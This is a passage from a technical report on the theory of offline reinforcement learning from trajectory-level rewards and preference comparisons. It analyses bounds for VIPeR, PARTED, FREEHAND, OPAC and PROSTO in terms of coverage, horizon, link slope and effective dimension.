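The theorem's noise is much larger than any noise in the experiments. With H = 10, n′ = 1,000, d̃ = 50 and δ = 0.05, σ is about 210 even without the term in B, although a trajectory's total reward is at most 10. Nguyen-Tang and Arora chose σ from values up to 10 in the experiments and did not split the log.

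The first experiments tested linear models on a linear decision process with horizons from 20 to 80. A greedy learner did badly. A method with an explicit penalty did better than linear VIPeR with fewer than about 400 trajectories, and the two performed equally well with more. The main neural experiments were on contextual bandits, where VIPeR had lower suboptimality than NeuraLCB and the greedy network. VIPeR also chose actions in constant time, while NeuraLCB's time grew with the size of the logged dataset and the width of the network.

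On 15 simulated robot-control datasets, a variant for continuous actions had the highest average score, 78.2, against 74.4 for the next best method. It used ten networks, noise of only 0.01, and an extra term that pulls each network's prediction for the current policy's actions towards the ensemble average. Without that term the method struggled to learn any good policy, so these results provide little evidence about pessimism from noise alone.

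### Splitting a total into step rewards

People often find it easier to judge a whole episode than each decision in it. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, where scoring every action takes a lot of work but scoring the finished drive is fairly easy. The paper's log contains n independent trajectories, each labelled with a single number r(τ) rather than a comparison with another trajectory. This number is the sum of H step rewards that the learner never sees.

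Treating the whole trajectory as one action in a bandit makes the number of possible policies grow exponentially with H. Practical methods instead divide the total reward among the steps. One of them, RUDDER, trains a network to predict the total from partial trajectories and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Xu and colleagues developed PARTED (pessimistic value iteration with reward decomposition) to provide a method of this kind with a guarantee for a fixed log.

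PARTED trains H reward networks together, all from the same initial weights w₀. Let x_h be the input that describes the state and action at step h. The networks minimize

Σ_τ [ Σ_h f(x_h; θ_h) − r(τ) ]² + λ Σ_h ‖θ_h − w₀‖².

Only the sum of the per-step predictions has to match the label, so there are many ways to divide the label among the steps. The regularizer favours those that move the weights least. For example, if the dataset had one trajectory with a total reward of 1 and two steps with feature vectors of equal norm, each step would get the same share.

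A second set of networks predicts the next state's value by regressing V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) on x_h. VIPeR needs only one regression per step because it can add the observed reward to this target. PARTED has to fit rewards on whole trajectories and next-state values on single steps, then add the two predictions.

In the linearized model, the features of a trajectory are the tangent features of its H steps, stacked into one long vector Φ(τ). The corresponding kernel is the sum

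K_H(τ, τ′) = Σ_h K(x_h, x′_h).

Two trajectories are similar if they are similar at the same steps. Suppose "left" and "right" have perpendicular features of length 1. Then the trajectory left–right has kernel value 2 with itself, 1 with left–left, and 0 with right–left, although right–left contains the same two actions.

The penalty has to convert uncertainty about totals into uncertainty about one step. Let Σ = λI + Σ_τ Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ. Xu and colleagues define a "one-block-hot" vector Φ_h(x), which contains the tangent features of x in block h and zeros in all other blocks. PARTED then subtracts

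Γ_h(x) = β₁‖Φ_h(x)‖_{Σ⁻¹} + β₂‖g(x)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹},

where Λ_h is the usual covariance matrix for step h. The first term accounts for the estimated reward and the second for the estimated value of the next state. If two steps always varied together in the log, Σ would have a small eigenvalue in the direction that raises one reward and lowers the other, and the first term would be large for both steps.

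### The bound for total rewards

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues sets λ = 1 + 1/n for both regressions and uses penalty weights of at least

β₁ = H√( 4a²λ/d + 2 log det(I + **K**_H/λ) + 10 log(nH²) ),

β₂ = H√( 8b²λ/d + 4 max_h log det(I + **K**_h/λ) + 6c + 16 log(nH² N_ε) ).

The matrices **K**_H and **K**_h contain the kernel values of the logged trajectories and of their h-th steps. The constants a and b bound the complexity of the rewards and of the expected next-state values, d is the input dimension, and c ≥ 1 sets how fine the cover is. PARTED does not split the log, so β₂ contains a covering number. With probability at least 1 − 1/(n²H⁴), the theorem gives suboptimality of order

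H max(β₁, β₂)/√n,

up to logarithms, plus an approximation error that vanishes as the network gets wider.

Corollary 1 assumes that the kernels have finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, D₁ for the sum kernel and D₂ for the step kernel. With D_eff = max(D₁, D₂), the bound becomes

D_eff H²/√n,

again up to logarithms and the approximation error. The log-determinants alone would contribute only √D_eff. The other factor of √D_eff comes from the covering number, because V̂_{h+1} contains a penalty whose shape depends on a matrix. A D × D matrix has about D² free entries, so log N_ε grows like D² and its square root like D.

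The horizon also affects D_eff, because a trajectory in a linear decision process with d features per step has dH features. Setting D_eff = dH gives a bound of dH³/√n, which Xu and colleagues also prove directly for the linear case. They compare it with the dH²/√n bound for pessimistic value iteration with a reward at every step. They attribute the extra factor of H to the trajectory regression, which they say "inevitably" introduces more uncertainty.

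The extra factor of H may be avoidable. In the linear theorem, β₁ is of order H√(dH), so the reward penalties contribute only √d·H^(5/2)/√n. The dH³ term comes from β₂, where the covering argument counts all (dH)² entries of Σ⁻¹. But the penalty at step h depends only on the d × d block of Σ⁻¹ for that step. Counting only that block would reduce β₂ to order dH and the whole bound to the larger of dH² and √d·H^(5/2), divided by √n.

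The bounds of the two algorithms look similar but rest on different conditions:

| | VIPeR | PARTED |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One reward per step | One total per trajectory |
| Source of pessimism | Minimum over noisy fits | Explicit penalty |
| Treatment of the learned target | A separate group of trajectories for each step | Covering number |
| Trajectories in the log | May depend on earlier ones | Independent |
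| Training | Gradient descent | Exact minimum of a non-convex loss |
| Coverage | C_sa finite for the best policy | Smallest covariance eigenvalues above a constant |
| Order of the bound | C·H^(5/2)·d̃/√n | D_eff·H²/√n |

PARTED's bound contains no coverage coefficient because Xu and colleagues treat the smallest eigenvalues as constants. Each such eigenvalue ξ enters the proof as 1/√ξ and is at most 1/d, so treating it as a constant hides another factor of at least √d. This may explain why Xu and colleagues quote a rate of dH²/√n for the step-reward algorithm of Jin and colleagues, while Nguyen-Tang and Arora quote d^(3/2)H²/√n.

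### An eigenvalue that is always zero

Xu and colleagues require a positive lower bound on all eigenvalues of E_μ[Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ], the average covariance of trajectory features under the behaviour policy, and of the corresponding matrix of tangent features for each step. The proof uses this condition to show that every penalty norm falls as 1/√n. The following check of the condition is original to this report and concerns the April 2023 text. A later version or a follow-up paper may use a different condition.

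PARTED's initialization already violates the condition. Like NeuraLCB, it starts from mirrored pairs of hidden units, which in PARTED have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing signs. For any input, the tangent features of such a pair are z and −z, so changing both units' incoming weights by the same amount has no first-order effect on the output. In a network of 2m units with d inputs, at least md eigenvalues of each step's matrix are therefore zero, regardless of the logged data. The same zeros appear in every block of the trajectory matrix.

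Independent initial weights would not solve the problem. With a ReLU activation and inputs of length 1, the tangent features have length at most 1, so the smallest of the step matrix's 2md eigenvalues is at most 1/(2md). The theorem needs a large m because its proof leaves an approximation error of order H^(23/6) n^(5/3)/m^(1/6). For ten steps and 1,000 trajectories, m must be about 10⁵³ to reduce this error to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, which makes the factor 1/√ξ more than 10²⁶.

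Considering only directions that some input's features can reach removes the problem caused by the mirrored units. With this restriction, if the kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, each step's matrix can also have a smallest eigenvalue that does not depend on the width. But the trajectory matrix remains singular, for a reason unrelated to neural networks.

### Reward shifts that no total reveals

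Consider a problem with two steps, one state per step, and two actions, left and right. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, so all four trajectories are equally likely to appear in the log. If every reward at step 1 rises by c and every reward at step 2 falls by c, all four totals stay the same, so total-reward labels cannot reveal the shift, however many are collected.

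Each action has its own coordinate, so the trajectory matrix has four eigenvectors. Each corresponds to a possible change in the rewards:

| Change at step 1 (left, right) | Change at step 2 (left, right) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0.5 |
| +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 0 |

The matrix is singular although the behaviour policy covers everything as evenly as possible, and there are no unused coordinates to remove.

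The same shift exists in every linear decision process with H ≥ 2 steps. The next-state probabilities are linear in the features and add up to 1, so some weight vector v satisfies ⟨φ(s, a), v⟩ = 1 for every state and action. Adding cv to the reward weights at step 1 and subtracting it from those at step 2 leaves every trajectory's total reward unchanged. The condition in the linear theorem therefore never holds for these processes.

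For networks, Xu and colleagues assume that the model can represent the expected next-state value of any bounded function. This includes constant functions, whose expected next-state value is the same constant. A wide network can therefore produce the shift almost exactly, and the eigenvalue in that direction approaches zero as the width grows.

The learner could use any of the shifted reward functions and still find the best policy, because the shifts do not change the total reward of any trajectory and so do not change the expected total of any policy.

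The per-step penalty, however, measures uncertainty about each step's reward separately, and this uncertainty never goes away. In the two-step example with λ = 1, the squared norm for going left at step 1 is

(1/4)/(1 + n) + (1/2)/(1 + n/2) + 1/4.

The first two terms vanish as the log grows. The last comes from the undetectable shift, so the norm approaches 0.5 instead of zero.

With 10,000 trajectories, the formula for β₁ gives about 25. The reward penalty is therefore about 12.6 at each step, while the total reward is at most 2. PARTED clips negative estimates to zero, so every action has an estimated value of zero and the learner has no basis for choosing between left and right. More data does not help, because β₁ grows slowly with n while the norm stays near 0.5.

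The lower bounds are still valid. Xu and colleagues prove, without the eigenvalue condition, that suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, plus approximation error. In this example, the penalty sum never becomes small.

Without clipping, the learner would still choose correctly in the two-step example, because the lasting part of the penalty is the same for left and right. This is not true in general. Suppose a start state has three actions. The first always leads to state U and the other two to state V, and U and V each offer three actions. One can raise the reward for reaching U and lower all rewards in U by the same amount, or do the same for V.

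At λ = 1, the lasting norms are 0.50 for actions on the path through U and 0.45 for those on the path through V. The norm is lower for V because more actions share its shift. With 10,000 trajectories, β₁ is at least 20, so the total penalty over two steps is larger for U than for V by more than 2. Total rewards can differ by at most 2, so the unclipped learner would avoid U even if every trajectory through U earned 2 and every trajectory through V earned nothing.

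### How one might repair the penalty

The simplest change is to penalize whole policies instead of steps. A policy's expected total reward depends on its average trajectory features, E_π[Φ(τ)], which are perpendicular to every harmless shift. In the two-step example, the norm for the policy that always goes left is √(3/n), or 0.017 for 10,000 trajectories, while the two per-step norms add up to 1. But this norm does not split into a sum over steps, so the learner has to search over policies instead of working backwards. It also has to know or estimate the transition probabilities to compute the average.

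One fix that keeps value iteration is to remove the harmless directions from Φ_h(x) before taking its norm. The confidence interval would then apply to a shifted version of the true rewards with the same totals, which is enough for choosing a policy. In the example, the squared norm falls to about 1.25/n, so with 10,000 trajectories the norm is about 0.011 and the penalty is about 0.28 per step. Shifted rewards can be negative, so the algorithm would also need a different clipping range for its estimates.

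The repair should remove only directions that leave the total reward of every *possible* trajectory unchanged, since a direction that preserves just the logged totals can still matter. In the mixed log, half the trajectories go left then right and the other half go right then left. Raising the reward for left by 1 and lowering the reward for right by 1 at both steps changes neither logged total. But it raises the total for going left twice by 2, which can change which policy is best, so the penalty should stay large in this direction. Identifying the harmless directions requires some knowledge of which transitions can occur, although moving a constant amount of reward from one step to another is always harmless.

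For a wide network, the remaining eigenvalues can still be arbitrarily close to zero. A repaired theorem would therefore need to replace the smallest eigenvalue with a coefficient for the best policy alone, as VIPeR does for step rewards. For total-reward labels, this coefficient would compare the error in the best policy's rewards, after removing harmless shifts, with the error in the logged totals. The density ratio C_sa that Ren and Xie use does not require a nonsingular feature matrix, but it cannot be the only condition, because it is finite in the mixed log for the policy that goes left twice.

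## Comparing whole trajectories

For comparisons between whole trajectories, theorists have proved guarantees with general classes of reward functions, but not for neural networks trained by gradient descent.

### Planning against the worst plausible reward

The FREEHAND algorithm of Zhan and colleagues accepts any class of reward functions r(τ), including functions that are not sums over steps. It keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood on the n comparisons is within ζ of the maximum, and it returns the policy

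π̂ = argmax_π min_r ( E_π[r(τ)] − E_ref[r(τ)] ),

where the minimum runs over the functions it kept and E_ref averages over the reference trajectories. The search includes policies that remember the whole history, because the best next action can depend on earlier ones when the reward is not a sum.

The threshold ζ is a constant times log(N/δ). Here N is the bracketing number, roughly how many functions it takes to approximate every preference model in the class to within 1/n. For rewards that are linear in d features, log N is about d log n. With this threshold, the true reward r* is among the functions kept, with high probability. Every function kept also predicts the label probabilities with a mean squared error of at most order log(N/δ)/n on pairs like those in the log. An error in a reward difference is at most 1/γ times the error in the probability, where γ is the link slope. Writing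 g = r* − r for the error of a candidate, this gives

E_log[ (g(τ⁰) − g(τ¹))² ] ≤ c log(N/δ)/(γ²n).

The coverage coefficient C_r converts this error on logged pairs into an error on the target policy's trajectories. Because π̂ maximises the worst case, only the target's error matters, and FREEHAND loses at most

(C_r/γ) √( c log(N/δ)/n )

relative to the target policy.

This bound assumes known transition probabilities. When they are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition models and plans against the worst combination of model and reward. This adds a term of order H·r_max·C_P √(log(H N_P/δ)/n) to the bound, where r_max is the largest possible total reward, C_P measures coverage for the transitions, and N_P is the bracketing number of the transition models. The link slope does not appear in this term because the log records the next states directly.

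Solving the max-min problem exactly is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on r with a likelihood penalty and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward, but their theorem does not cover this version.

### When state–action coverage is enough

C_r is at most √C_tr, so coverage of whole trajectories is always sufficient. But the trajectory ratio C_tr can be exponentially larger than the state–action ratio C_sa, and the two main papers on the subject seem to disagree about whether C_sa is enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not, even if the reward is a sum over steps. For any C > 1, some problems with C_sa ≤ C have a loss of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), however long the log is. For the same kind of reward, Ren and Xie prove an upper bound that depends only on C_sa.

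The two results make different assumptions about the log. For C = 2, the hard log of Zhan and colleagues is the mixed log described earlier, in which half the episodes go left then right and the other half right then left. Consider two problems with this log, one where each left step earns 1 and each right step earns nothing, and one where these rewards are swapped. Every logged pair is a tie in both problems, so the learner cannot tell which problem it faces. The best policy earns 2 in each problem, and any learner falls at least 1 short of that in one of them.

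No single Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state, could have produced this log. The second action depends on the first, although the state is the same after either. Ren and Xie assume that a Markov behaviour policy μ produced the log. They can then use an inequality from a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, which holds for any function g of state and action:

( E_π[Σ_h g(s_h, a_h)] )² ≤ H · C_sa(π) · E_μ[ (Σ_h g(s_h, a_h))² ].

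To see why this requires a Markov policy, let A_h(s, a) be the change in the expected sum of g from taking action a in state s at step h instead of following μ there. The sum of g along a logged trajectory equals its mean, plus the A_h of each action taken, plus fluctuations from the random transitions. If μ uses only the current state, these terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum is at least Σ_h E_μ[A_h²]. Errors at different steps therefore cannot cancel in every logged trajectory the way they do in the mixed log. Switching from μ to π changes the expected sum by Σ_h E_π[A_h], and each term is at most √((C_sa − 1) E_μ[A_h²]).

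The same argument gives a bound on the coefficient in FREEHAND's guarantee. The bound is original to this report. If both logged trajectories and the reference come from the same Markov policy, and rewards are sums over steps, then

C_r² ≤ H(C_sa − 1)/2.

On the earlier chain, where C_sa = 2, the right-hand side is H/2, which is exactly the value of C_r² found there.

A log that mixes several policies causes no problem if one of them is Markov, covers the target by itself, and contributes a reasonable share of the trajectories. Including the whole history in the state would make any log Markov, but a state–action pair at the last step would then be a whole trajectory, so C_sa would equal C_tr.

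For rewards that are not sums, C_sa is not enough even with a Markov log. A result of Ren and Xie on tasks in which every step must succeed separates the two kinds of coverage, C_sa and C_tr. Zhan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √((C − 1)/n) for general trajectory rewards with C_tr ≤ C and large n, but this bound does not separate them, because C_sa and C_tr are equal in the hard problem used for C ≥ 2.

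| Reward | Source of the log | Is a finite C_sa enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over steps | One Markov policy | Yes |
| Sum over steps | Any distribution of trajectories | No |
| Any function of the trajectory | One Markov policy | Not in general: the log may need about 2^H trajectories |

### An actor and a pessimistic critic

The algorithm of Ren and Xie, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), does not have to search over all policies at once. In its basic version, each trajectory has a numerical label between 0 and H whose mean is the total reward. OPAC starts from the policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two operations K times:

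1. It chooses a reward function r and a value function f, called the critic, that together minimize a sum of three terms. These are the critic's estimate of how much better the current policy is than the behaviour policy, a penalty if f violates the Bellman equation under r, and a penalty if r does not fit the labels.
2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f(s, a)/η), for a constant η, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

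At deployment, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. OPAC is pessimistic because its minimization makes the current policy look as bad relative to the behaviour policy as the data allow. Moving a constant reward from one step to another does not change this comparison, so OPAC is unaffected by the undetectable shifts that keep PARTED's penalties from shrinking.

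The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true rewards and that the critic class is complete for *every* candidate reward function, not just the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, suboptimality is then at most of order

H²√(C_sa/n) + H²/√K,

up to logarithms and approximation errors. Ren and Xie also prove that any algorithm loses at least a constant times H²/√n on some problems with deterministic transitions and C_sa ≤ 2, provided H is large enough and n ≥ 64H². Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε therefore takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories. For logs with a reward at every step, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε², and they attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one label.

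How much this compression increases the loss depends on the noise in the labels. The hard problem is a chain with one state per step and two actions. If the behaviour policy picks actions by coin toss and the log records a noisy reward at each step, a learner can estimate the gap between the actions separately at each step and loses about H/√n in total. If the label is instead the sum of H independent step rewards, its variance is at most H/4, and least squares loses about H^(3/2)/√n. A loss of H²/√n requires noisier labels, such as a score that is always either 0 or H. For H = 20, matching the loss from step rewards requires a log 400 times as long with these noisier labels, or 20 times as long with the summed rewards.

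The upper and lower bounds match only if one ignores the size of the function classes. Reward fitting contributes a term of order H^(3/2)√(C_sa log|R|/n) to OPAC's bound, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. On a chain with known transitions, reward fitting is the only source of error, so a loss of H²/√n is possible only if log|R| is at least of order H. For example, there are 2^H candidates if the better action at each step is unknown. Ren and Xie's notation hides log|R| as a logarithmic factor. Including it would make their upper bound at least H^(5/2)/√n on the hard chain.

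The policy class may be a larger problem. The proof takes a union bound over a finite class that must contain every policy OPAC produces, and each policy depends on the sum of all earlier critics. If the critics are linear in d features, so are their sums, and the logarithm of the class size grows like d log K over K rounds. For a general class F of critics, simple counting gives a logarithm of up to K log|F|. The bound then does not shrink if K ≥ n, which Ren and Xie choose to remove the optimization error. Stopping after about √n rounds would balance the statistical and optimization errors, but the loss would fall only as n^(−1/4).

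### When every step must succeed

A proof with one wrong step is wrong. Ren and Xie model such tasks by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and multiplying the rewards instead of adding them, so a trajectory counts only if every step succeeds. For any learner, the worst-case expected loss is then at least

¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)),

even with deterministic transitions and C_sa ≤ 2. An expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 256 for H = 10 and about 262,000 for H = 20.

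The difficulty appears in a chain of H steps where one of two actions is correct at each step and the behaviour policy chooses between them uniformly at random. A logged trajectory succeeds with probability 2^(−H), and all failures have the same label, whether they contain one mistake or ten. If the log showed whether each step succeeded, a single trajectory would reveal the correct action at every step. Comparing trajectories does not help, because two failed trajectories are tied and their preference label is random.

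Step rewards can also be combined in ways between a sum and a product, and Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe some of the tractable cases. The first, κ_μ, is the mean squared difference between two reward functions, summed over the steps, divided by the mean squared difference between the outcomes they predict. It is large if very different step rewards can lead to nearly the same outcomes. On the all-success chain, changing the correct action at one step changes the outcome of only two of the 2^H trajectories, so κ_μ is at least 2^(H−1). The second, χ_μ, makes the same comparison with one-step Bellman targets in place of outcomes. The error bound for a generalized version of OPAC has one term that grows like √κ_μ and another like √χ_μ, so it is polynomial in H only if both coefficients are.

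For ordinary sums, χ_μ is 1, but κ_μ is infinite whenever the class contains two reward functions that differ only by a constant moved from one step to another. The basic theorem avoids this problem because it requires only the totals to be accurate, and the individual step rewards can be wrong.

### The link slope at long horizons

To use OPAC with comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the squared error in the reward fit with the logistic loss. Their Theorem 3 bounds the suboptimality, up to approximation and optimization errors, by order

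√(1 + 1/α_C) · [ H²√(C_sa/n) + √(c_C H C_sa/n) ].

They conclude that comparisons preserve the leading dependence on the horizon H, up to the preference constants α_C and c_C, which describe the comparison model when total rewards range from 0 to H. They treat this model as fixed, but the range of totals grows with H, so the constants can also depend on H.

The Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to the difference between two trajectories' total rewards. If the totals lie in [0, H], they can differ by up to H, and the slope of the logistic function at H falls roughly like e^(−H). Dividing the totals by H first keeps the slope close to 0.2.

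| Horizon H | Link slope, totals in [0, H] | One over the slope | Link slope, totals scaled to [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.197 |

Zhan and colleagues point out that their bound can grow like e^H for this reason. On the ten-step chain, C_r² = 5 for sums over steps. With log N = 100 and the constant set to 1, FREEHAND needs about 2.4 × 10¹¹ comparisons to guarantee a loss of at most 1. With scaled totals, it needs about 1.3 million comparisons for the same relative accuracy.

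The factor in Theorem 3 may grow more slowly, but still exponentially. If the true difference between two trajectories is H and a model predicts H − 1, the expected logistic loss increases by only about 0.72e^(−H). Any constant α_C that converts logistic loss into squared error over the whole range of totals can therefore be no larger than about 0.72e^(−H), so √(1/α_C) is at least about 14 for H = 5 and 26,000 for H = 20. The "leading" term H²√(C_sa/n) omits this factor.

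On many logs, the worst-case slope is far too pessimistic. Suppose a log from the chain with H = 20, where left earns 1 and right earns nothing, compares pairs of trajectories whose actions were chosen by coin toss. Their totals typically differ by about 3, and the slope averages 0.11 over the pairs, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the worst case. Going left throughout earns 10 more on average than tossing coins, and with 10,000 comparisons the maximum likelihood estimate of this advantage has a standard error of about 0.2.

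When transitions are random, the amount of data needed can actually grow exponentially, as this example, original to this report, shows. The first action chooses between a safe path and a gamble, and 20 more steps follow. The gamble earns 20 or 0 with equal probability, so it is worth 10 on average. The safe path always earns the same amount, either 9 or 11, and the learner has to find out which. The behaviour policy chooses by a fair coin toss, so C_sa = 2.

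Nearly all the information is in the upsets, where the labeller prefers the safe path to a total of 20 or prefers a total of 0 to the safe path. An upset occurs about once in 29,000 comparisons, so a log of 10,000 has a 70% chance of containing none, leaving the learner to guess. With 40 steps, possible gamble totals of 40 and 0, and a safe total of 19 or 21, the rate falls to about one in 630 million. Deciding whether a gamble is worthwhile requires knowing the size of the differences in total reward, and comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contain almost no information about it.

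Scaling the totals by 1/H removes the exponential, but a difference of 1 in the total then changes the log-odds by only 1/H. If α_C is a conversion constant of the kind above, √(1/α_C) therefore grows in proportion to H. Scaling also assumes that labellers become no more certain as trajectories get longer, even if one trajectory is better by the same amount at every step.

Comparing actions instead of trajectories is another way to avoid the exponential. Suppose labellers judge two actions in the same state by the total reward each would lead to under the best policy. The slope of the link function then depends only on the range of the optimal advantages, which are the differences between each action's value and the best action's value. This range can stay small even when total rewards are large. With these labels, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound for a greedy learner without pessimism,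 assuming that near-ties between actions are rare in the states the best policy visits. If the best action always leads by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

### Kernels, with a learner that explores

The closest published result to a tangent-kernel theorem for trajectory comparisons is for online learning. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), the learner chooses two policies in each of K rounds. Both policies start from the same state, and the learner sees the two trajectories and one label. Regret is the sum over rounds of the best policy's value minus the average value of the two chosen policies.

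The reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features of a known kernel, with norms of at most 1. The eigenvalues of the kernel must decay at least as fast as j^(−p) for some p > 1, and the eigenfunctions must be bounded. Under these conditions, regret is of order

K^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))),

up to logarithms. For p = 3, this is K^(5/6), so the average loss per round falls as K^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. For very fast decay, the exponent approaches 1/2. The result covers all kernels in the Matérn family, for which p = 2ν/d + 1, where ν measures smoothness and d is the input dimension. Pavlovic and colleagues describe their algorithm, PROSTO, as the first with sublinear regret for this family when the feedback consists of preferences.

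PROSTO fits the rewards by regularized kernel logistic regression, using the difference between the summed features of the two trajectories as the input for each label. It estimates the expected value of the next state separately, as PARTED does, and adds this to the estimated reward. PROSTO also adds a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, which makes the learner try different trajectories in different rounds. It cannot add a bonus for uncertain trajectories because the learner does not know in advance which trajectory a policy will produce.

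The running time is polynomial in K. Chen and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved online guarantees for general classes of preference functions in *Human-in-the-loop*, but their method has to optimize over the entire policy space, as Pavlovic and colleagues note.

PROSTO's exploration cannot be used with a fixed log, because the learner cannot collect the trajectories that the random function favors. The theorem also applies to a fixed kernel and involves no trained network. The link constant is again the worst case over differences from −H to H, so it grows like e^H.

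### Putting comparisons into the tangent-feature regression

We now replace PARTED's total-reward regression with a logistic regression on comparisons. The derivation below is original to this report and applies to the linearized network.

As before, Φ(τ) stacks the tangent features of a trajectory's H steps into one vector. For comparison i, let Z_i = Φ(τ_i¹) − Φ(τ_i⁰). The total reward of τ is ⟨Φ(τ), u*⟩ with ‖u*‖ ≤ B, and the learner minimizes the regularized logistic loss over the ball ‖u‖ ≤ B. This is the earlier pessimistic bandit problem with Z_i in place of the difference between two actions' features. The same confidence bound ‖û − u*‖_Λ ≤ β therefore holds, with Λ = (λ/γ)I + Σ_i Z_i Z_iᵀ and the earlier formulas for β and the log-determinant D. Here γ is the smallest slope of the link function over the differences in total reward that weights in the ball can predict.

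To run value iteration, the learner would need a penalty for each step, such as β‖Φ_h(x)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where Φ_h(x) contains the tangent features of x in block h and zeros elsewhere. This penalty never shrinks, because adding a constant to all the rewards at a single step doesn't change any comparison. Every trajectory has exactly one action at that step, so both totals rise equally. With total-reward labels, such a shift was undetectable only if the rewards at another step fell by the same amount.

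The two-step chain with a coin-tossing behaviour policy shows how large the penalty is. With B = 1, predicted differences are at most 2, so γ = 0.105. At λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, 10,000 comparisons give β ≈ 46, and the squared norm for going left at step 1 is

½/(λ/γ + n) + ½/(λ/γ).

The first term vanishes as the log grows, but the second stays at about 0.05. The penalty is about 10 per step, even though total rewards differ by at most 2. With a million comparisons, the penalty rises to about 12 because β grows. An ensemble that takes the minimum over noisy fits at each step, as VIPeR does, would have the same problem because the spread of its predictions is proportional to the same norm.

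Penalizing differences between policy values avoids the problem. Let

v_π = E_π[Φ(τ)] − E_ref[Φ(τ)],

and let the learner pick the policy with the largest lower bound ⟨v_π, û⟩ − β‖v_π‖_{Λ⁻¹}. Adding a constant at one step raises the values of π and the reference by the same amount, so v_π has no component in that direction. By the same argument as in the bandit case, suboptimality relative to any target π is at most 2β‖v_π‖_{Λ⁻¹}. In the example, with coin tossing as the reference and going left twice as the target, this bound is 0.91 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.11 with a million.

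For fixed features and known transitions, this is essentially the trajectory bound of Zhu and colleagues, with D in place of the number of features. If a Markov behaviour policy produced all the trajectories and also serves as the reference, the earlier bound on C_r applies to ‖v_π‖ as well. Once the log is long enough for the average of Z_i Z_iᵀ to be close to its expectation, suboptimality is at most about

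2β √( H(C_sa − 1)/(2n) ),

which is of order (1/γ)√(D·H·C_sa/n) when label noise dominates. The bound needs no smallest eigenvalue, only single-policy coverage. Its weak point is 1/γ, which grows like e^H unless the totals are scaled.

### What a full offline neural theorem would still need

Like the policy-level repair suggested for PARTED, this penalty requires the transition probabilities and a search over policies. OPAC avoids both requirements by using a critic in place of the transition probabilities, which makes it a promising starting point for a neural version. That version would require proving that a class of wide networks is complete for every reward network the algorithm might consider, and bounding the number of policies that sums of such critics can produce. Linear critics allow such a bound, but the theorem requires clipping their values to [0, H], after which their sums are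 no longer linear.

Another gap is that OPAC assumes an exact joint minimum over critics and rewards, with a further minimization inside the Bellman penalty. No one trains networks to an exact minimum of such a problem. A proof for gradient descent would also have to control the linearization error over whole trajectories. Comparing two trajectories of length H involves 2H network outputs, so an error of ε in each can change the predicted difference by as much as 2Hε.

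A useful theorem would also replace the smallest link slope with an average over the logged pairs, weighted by how informative each pair is about the target policy. This would remove almost all of the exponential factor on the 20-step chain but correctly keep it in the gambling example.

Finally, the proof would need a condition on how the log was collected. When developers collect trajectories from several versions of a system, the log comes from a mixture of policies. Such a log can have a small C_sa even if no single version covers the target, and the two reward functions in the mixed log show that comparisons may then give no information about which policy is best.

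## How effective dimension, coverage and horizon multiply

Almost every bound in the earlier sections is the product of an effective dimension, a coverage coefficient, a power of the horizon H and, for comparisons, one over the link slope, divided by √n. These factors are not independent, because the effective dimension can grow with the horizon and the length of the log, and is often smaller when the log has poor coverage.

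### Three quantities called effective dimension

The normalized log-determinant d̃ of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues depends on the contexts in the logged data. The maximum information gain, gain(n), is half the largest log-determinant over all sets of n inputs, regardless of which inputs were logged. The corollary of Xu and colleagues uses the rank of the kernel, which is its number of nonzero eigenvalues.

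Suppose the tangent features have length 1 and lie along 50 perpendicular directions. An even log has 200 inputs in each direction. An uneven log has 9,951 inputs in one direction and a single input in each of the other 49. With λ = 1, and counting only logged inputs, the values are:

| Quantity | Even log | Uneven log |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized log-determinant d̃ | 28.8 | 4.7 |
| Half the log-determinant | 133 | 22 |
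| Maximum information gain | 133 | 133 |
| Rank | 50 | 50 |

If the directions are 50 actions in one context and the best action is one of the rare ones in the uneven log, the coverage coefficient C is 10,000 for the uneven log and 50 for the even one. The product C√(d̃/n) is then about 217 and 2.7, respectively. By this product the uneven log is the harder problem, although it looks easier by the first two measures. VIPeR's effective dimension d̃ counts only logged inputs, so a small value may only mean that the log neglects most directions.

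### From actions to pairs to trajectories

For comparisons, the kernel acts on pairs of actions:

K₂((x, x′), (z, z′)) = K(x, z) + K(x′, z′) − K(x, z′) − K(x′, z).

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the eigenvalues of this kernel are twice those of K. The information gain therefore grows at the same rate for pairs as for single actions. The rank cannot increase either, because differences between vectors in a 50-dimensional space stay in that space.

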